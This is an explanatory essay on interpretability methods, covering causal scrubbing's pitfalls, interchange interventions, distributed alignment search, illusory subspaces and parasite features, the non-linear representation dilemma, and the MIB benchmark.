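Causal scrubbing compares average loss, so it can miss errors that cancel. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), the task is to say whether two bits differ, but the network returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first. The scrubbed network is also right half the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though it is wrong about the network's output on half of the inputs.

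The same post also reports a more encouraging result. Its researchers built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested every possible order as a hypothesis. The correct order had no error after scrubbing, and the error grew as hypotheses got more of the order wrong.

Comparing the outputs for each input, as IIA does, avoids cancellation. In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one participant defended averaging on the grounds that some of a network's behaviour is noise, which an explanation of why the network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce. Another answered that a mechanism that makes no difference on average in one dataset might be essential or very harmful in another. The second argument is stronger if the explanation is meant to predict behaviour on new data, which is a large part of why safety researchers want explanations.

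Redwood Research acknowledged from the start that false hypotheses can pass. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. An incomplete hypothesis may also pass because it leaves out a part of the network that hurts performance on the inputs tested. Scrubbing permits only exact matches, so it can't exchange nearly equal values of a continuous feature or test a hypothesis about a property that only one input in the dataset has.

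Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. Suppose a network plays a game in which it can guess an unpredictable bit or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. On easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network guesses on easy rounds and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round if half the rounds are easy.

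The false hypothesis is that the network computes the answer on hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing can replace the network's response on a hard round with its response on an easy round where it guessed the bit the hard round requires. The scrubbed network answers half of the hard rounds, always correctly, and its average rises to about 2.6.

Redwood Research proposed handling such cases by letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. In the game, the adversary could separate easy rounds from hard ones, and the false gain would disappear. The researchers had no general way to do this when the adversary's graph of the network differed in structure from the original.

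### Later verdicts

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis. Passing the test proves little, because false hypotheses can make true predictions, but he argued in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that a true hypothesis should not fail. He was partly answering people who thought the test was too strict.

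He was much less sure about scores in the middle. A few months after publication, he commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he could interpret them: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. With the scores they had, he thought the explanations might be good enough for safety work or practically useless. He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

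In a later review he called the work a solid intellectual contribution and its metric the most reasonable available "by a pretty large margin". But he thought its main contribution was negative. Redwood had abandoned interpretability research partly because of the poor scores, and he wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations, which he considered infeasible for anything beyond toy models. He suspected few people had adopted scrubbing because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

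Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on small models. Explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic had passed it, and other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. This is compatible with Shlegeris's pessimism, which was about larger models, but it suggests that the low scores were due to problems with the explanations rather than a test that no explanation could pass.

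### Did Redwood duplicate the Stanford work?

Geiger and his colleagues had been publishing on interchange interventions since 2020, but Redwood's post did not cite them. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (February 2023), Stephen Casper accused the AI safety community of reinventing and renaming existing ideas. He called causal scrubbing "an exciting approach", but a commenter pointed to the research by Geiger, Icard and Christopher Potts and suggested that scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort. A Redwood author replied that they had known the Stanford work well before writing their post and thought it "importantly different", but had forgotten to cite it.

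A similar exchange took place under Redwood Research's own post. One reader said causal scrubbing seemed very similar to the Stanford work, and a reply called it "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter went through the differences and concluded that the two methods were different implementations of fundamentally the same idea, but later added that he had overlooked treeification.

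The basic experiment appeared in the Stanford papers before Redwood used it, and Redwood's post should have credited them. But those papers did not have a procedure that makes every permitted replacement at once, including in the parts of the model that supposedly don't matter. This procedure gives a single score for a whole explanation, which Shlegeris regards as causal scrubbing's core contribution.

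## What does the framework add to activation patching, and how far has it influenced the field?

Many interpretability researchers use activation patching, in which they replace some of a network's activations during a run and look at what happens to the output. This is half of the Geiger–Icard test. The framework adds the other half, which is to make the same swap in a high-level model to predict the result. Some researchers reserve the term "activation patching" for interchange interventions, while others also use it for ablations, such as setting activations to zero, or for arbitrary changes that are closer to steering. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Icard and their co-authors propose "activation patch" as the broad term for any intervention on a network's hidden activations. They keep "interchange intervention" for the specific operation, which works on any causal model, including the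 high-level one.

### What a patch can show

A patching experiment usually tests whether a component affects the model's output. Causal abstraction also requires a claim about which variable the component represents, and that claim has to predict the output of every swap.

A task from the benchmark *MIB* shows the difference. Suppose one multiple-choice question has options labelled A to D, and the fourth is right. Another has options labelled P to S, and the second is right. If we copy some activations from the model's run on the second question into its run on the first and the answer changes, those activations matter, but they could store either the position of the right option or its letter. The new answer should be B if they store the position and Q if they store the letter.

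Swaps that should change nothing are also informative. Suppose a network adds 17 and 25, and we think certain activations store whether to carry the one. Replacing them with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Using values from 28 + 36, which has a carry, should leave it at 42. If the answer becomes 64, the activations hold much more than the carry.

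Ablation is less informative than activation patching. The matching high-level model, like the one for causal scrubbing, has only an input, an output and a switch. Icard and his co-authors point out that such an experiment can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

### Mediation analysis and path patching

Mediation analysis, an older method from causal inference, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a neuron z holds 2x and the output is 3z + x. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 7, so the total effect is 7. If x rises to 1 but z is held at 0, the output is 1, which is the direct effect. If x stays at 0 but z is set to 2, the output is 6, which is the indirect effect through z.

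*Causal Abstraction* treats this as a special case. A hidden vector carries the whole effect exactly when the network reduces to a three-variable chain, input → hidden vector → output, with no direct arrow from input to output. The example has such an arrow, so z is only a partial mediator. The middle variable of the chain is still the raw activation, so mediation analysis can find an important location without showing what information it holds.

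Path patching targets the connection between two components rather than a single component. Suppose A copies the input, B and C each copy A, and the output is B + 10C. The base input is 0 and the source input is 1. Patching A changes the output from 0 to 11, because the change reaches both B and C. To isolate the connection from A to B, a researcher first runs the base input with A set to its source value and records B, which is 1. The researcher then runs the base input again, fixing only B to the recorded value, and the output is 1. This is one interchange intervention nested inside another, since the value given to B comes from a run that contained a swap. In larger networks, the researcher can also freeze other components during the first run to block indirect routes from A to B.

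These translations show which high-level model each of the older experiments tests, usually a very coarse one, but they don't make the experiments more powerful.

### Distributed alignment search

To test a finer hypothesis, researchers have to locate each of its variables in the network, and the location is often a direction instead of a set of neurons. We already knew the angle in the earlier example of two bits stored at 20°, but in a trained network someone has to search for the direction, and a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

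Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each high-level variable should get.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with a matrix Q.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and finish the run.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model and note its output.
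5. Adjust Q to make the network more likely to give that output, and repeat with other inputs.

The training loss is the sum, over all these swaps, of

−log(probability the network gives to the high-level model's output)

Training changes only Q and leaves the network's weights fixed. In the original method, researchers had to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* replaced that search with a mask learned along with the rotation.

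Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. DAS doesn't supply the algorithm. It also selects directions because swaps along them succeed, so a successful swap found by DAS warrants more scepticism than one the researcher specified in advance.

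### Illusory subspaces

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that a subspace can pass the test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this illusion as involving two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output but is dormant, so it doesn't vary with the input. A direction between them can seem to both separate the inputs and affect the output.

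For example, suppose a network stores an input bit x in neurons p and r, neuron q is always 0, and the output is r + 2q. Normally the output depends on x only through r. Take x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, and swap the component along the diagonal direction between p and q. This changes (p, q, r) from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 1, as if x had changed. Swapping along this diagonal also gives the expected output for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, although swapping p or q alone never changes the output.

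Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger, Icard and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing, according to Sutter and colleagues, that a genuine representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. If a network writes x equally into two neurons and later layers read only one, the direction that stores x is the diagonal between them. Using an ignored direction is therefore not proof of an illusion. Geiger also co-authored the published version of the objection.

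The reply seems right, but it doesn't cover the example with p, q and r, where the swap sets q to 0.5, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Swapping rotated coordinates can produce such values, but swapping whole neurons can't, because each neuron then takes a value it has on some real input.

Sutter and colleagues' objection is broader because it doesn't need a dormant direction. They call a candidate variable a parasite feature if it links one direction, which separates the inputs, to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Their first case is a deliberately absurd algorithm that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

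Suppose one direction holds gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another holds grammatical number, with negative values for singular and positive ones for plural. Both sentences have singular subjects, so "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). Replacing the coordinate of "man" along the diagonal with that of "woman" moves the activations to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". A map that can also stretch the space can push them well into the plural region. This fits what the researchers found in the language model Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had some effect, and adding a linear map on two of the rotated dimensions made it strong. The researchers also prove that some invertible linear map always succeeds if the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first direction and lie far enough from the border along the second. A similar theorem covers pure rotations, under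 stricter conditions.

Carrying the one is a more worrying case than the gender algorithm, which nobody would seriously propose, because it is how people add. *MIB* had used DAS and found only faint signs of a carry variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could control the carry much more reliably, for example by changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. A researcher could easily have reported this result as a discovery.

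Further checks suggest that the model was not computing a carry. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. In a comparison with subject–verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could line up. Deleting the two dimensions that the method had found reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same carry signal could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible method of addition.

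The experiments show that high accuracy under intervention, even with linear maps, is not enough to establish that a network uses a variable. Llama might still store a carry variable in a non-linear form, and the deletion result is not decisive on its own because language models can compensate for missing parts.

### Any algorithm in any network

The problem is much worse without the restriction to linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

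- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are reasonable for language models. The researchers show that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

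The second and third conditions make the theorem plausible. If the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can in effect look up that input and assign whatever value the algorithm would compute. After a swap, it can supply activations that lead to the required output. The computation that the explanation attributes to the network then happens in the map.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The first set used hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps located the two equality variables well in early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps had nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. They still reached over 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

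The second set used a sentence task in which the model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the two names appear. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn the task even when fully trained. The largest starts to learn it at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map reached almost perfect IIA at every stage. Linear maps came close only once training was complete.

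This creates the dilemma of the title: linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but sufficiently powerful maps find variables everywhere. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the old dispute about probes, in which researchers never agreed on how complex a probe could be before it learned the task itself. They noticed that the success of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own ability, which inclined them towards linear representations, but they couldn't formalise this intuition.

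Geiger and colleagues answered that contrived maps don't support generalisation. Generalisation matters because researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour, may want to know how it will change with further training, and often study tasks without exact boundaries.

One experiment supports them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. But the reply also describes suitable maps as strikingly hard to find, and says that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That was true of one algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else, and for which IIA stayed at about 50%. Reversible networks learned the maps for the main algorithms very well.

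As positive evidence, Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues on predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two others might be asked the same question in Turkish lira. They report that finding the relevant variables with linear maps helped to predict when the model would be right, in cases where other prediction methods could fail. The framework needs results like this, because a map that had merely memorised its training examples should not help with such predictions.

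Testing for generalisation is less certain to expose parasite features. Those maps worked on held-out examples, though these were of the same kind as the training examples. A map that links a real carry signal to a real steering direction might also still work if the wording changed. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as whether the network still adds correctly after they remove the supposed carry variable.

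It is also uncertain how much a restriction to linear maps would miss. Small recurrent networks can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, and no linear map can separate the two. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. If that remains true, the restriction would miss little in these models. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence of more complex representations, and recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, with checks for spurious pathways.

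### Evidence of influence

The popularity of activation patching is poor evidence of the framework's influence. Geiger and colleagues credit interchange interventions both to their own 2020 paper and to work by Jesse Vig and colleagues that same year, which came from mediation analysis. Path patching and causal scrubbing also have separate origins, and *Causal Abstraction* redescribed them later. The use of DAS, IIA and the formal definitions is better evidence, because these come from the Stanford programme or from the theory it adapted.

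The clearest case is *MIB*, which Aaron Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two tracks, entrants identify which parts of a network matter for a task, which doesn't require a high-level algorithm. The other track applies causal abstraction directly. Entrants say where a network stores a given variable, and for most tasks the score is IIA. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B as average IIA across layers, in per cent, with the best layer's score in brackets.

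| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Sparse autoencoders learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On this benchmark, those features were no better than individual neurons, although many researchers had hoped they would be the natural units of a network. DAS did best overall, but it has the advantage of using the high-level model's answers to build its directions, while the other methods use those answers only to select from features they already have. The comparison shows that better directions exist than the autoencoders found, but it doesn't show how to find them without a hypothesis.

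Geiger is joint first author of *MIB*, so the benchmark is not independent adoption of the framework, but it did give other groups a reason to use the framework. The BlackboxNLP workshop based a community competition on *MIB* in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on the causal-variable track from methods with non-linear components. Given the results on random networks, it is hard to know how much of that is progress. As a useful precaution, *MIB*'s private test set for the sentence task about who gave what to whom uses names that are absent from the public data.

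Other researchers, including critics, have adopted the formal theory. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses causal abstraction to define a network's representations, compressing each circuit into a chain with one step per layer so that circuits are easier to compare. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) relies on the result that a reversible re-description can be combined with another exact transformation, then uses constructive abstraction to specify which block of variables holds each concept. Both critical papers led by Denis Sutter, of ETH Zurich, state their objections in the framework's terms and use DAS to test them.

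There is less evidence that the framework has influenced the large AI companies. Christopher Potts, a co-author of much of the Stanford work, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic organised with the company Goodfire. This shows contact between the programme and Anthropic, but not that Anthropic uses causal abstraction in its own research.
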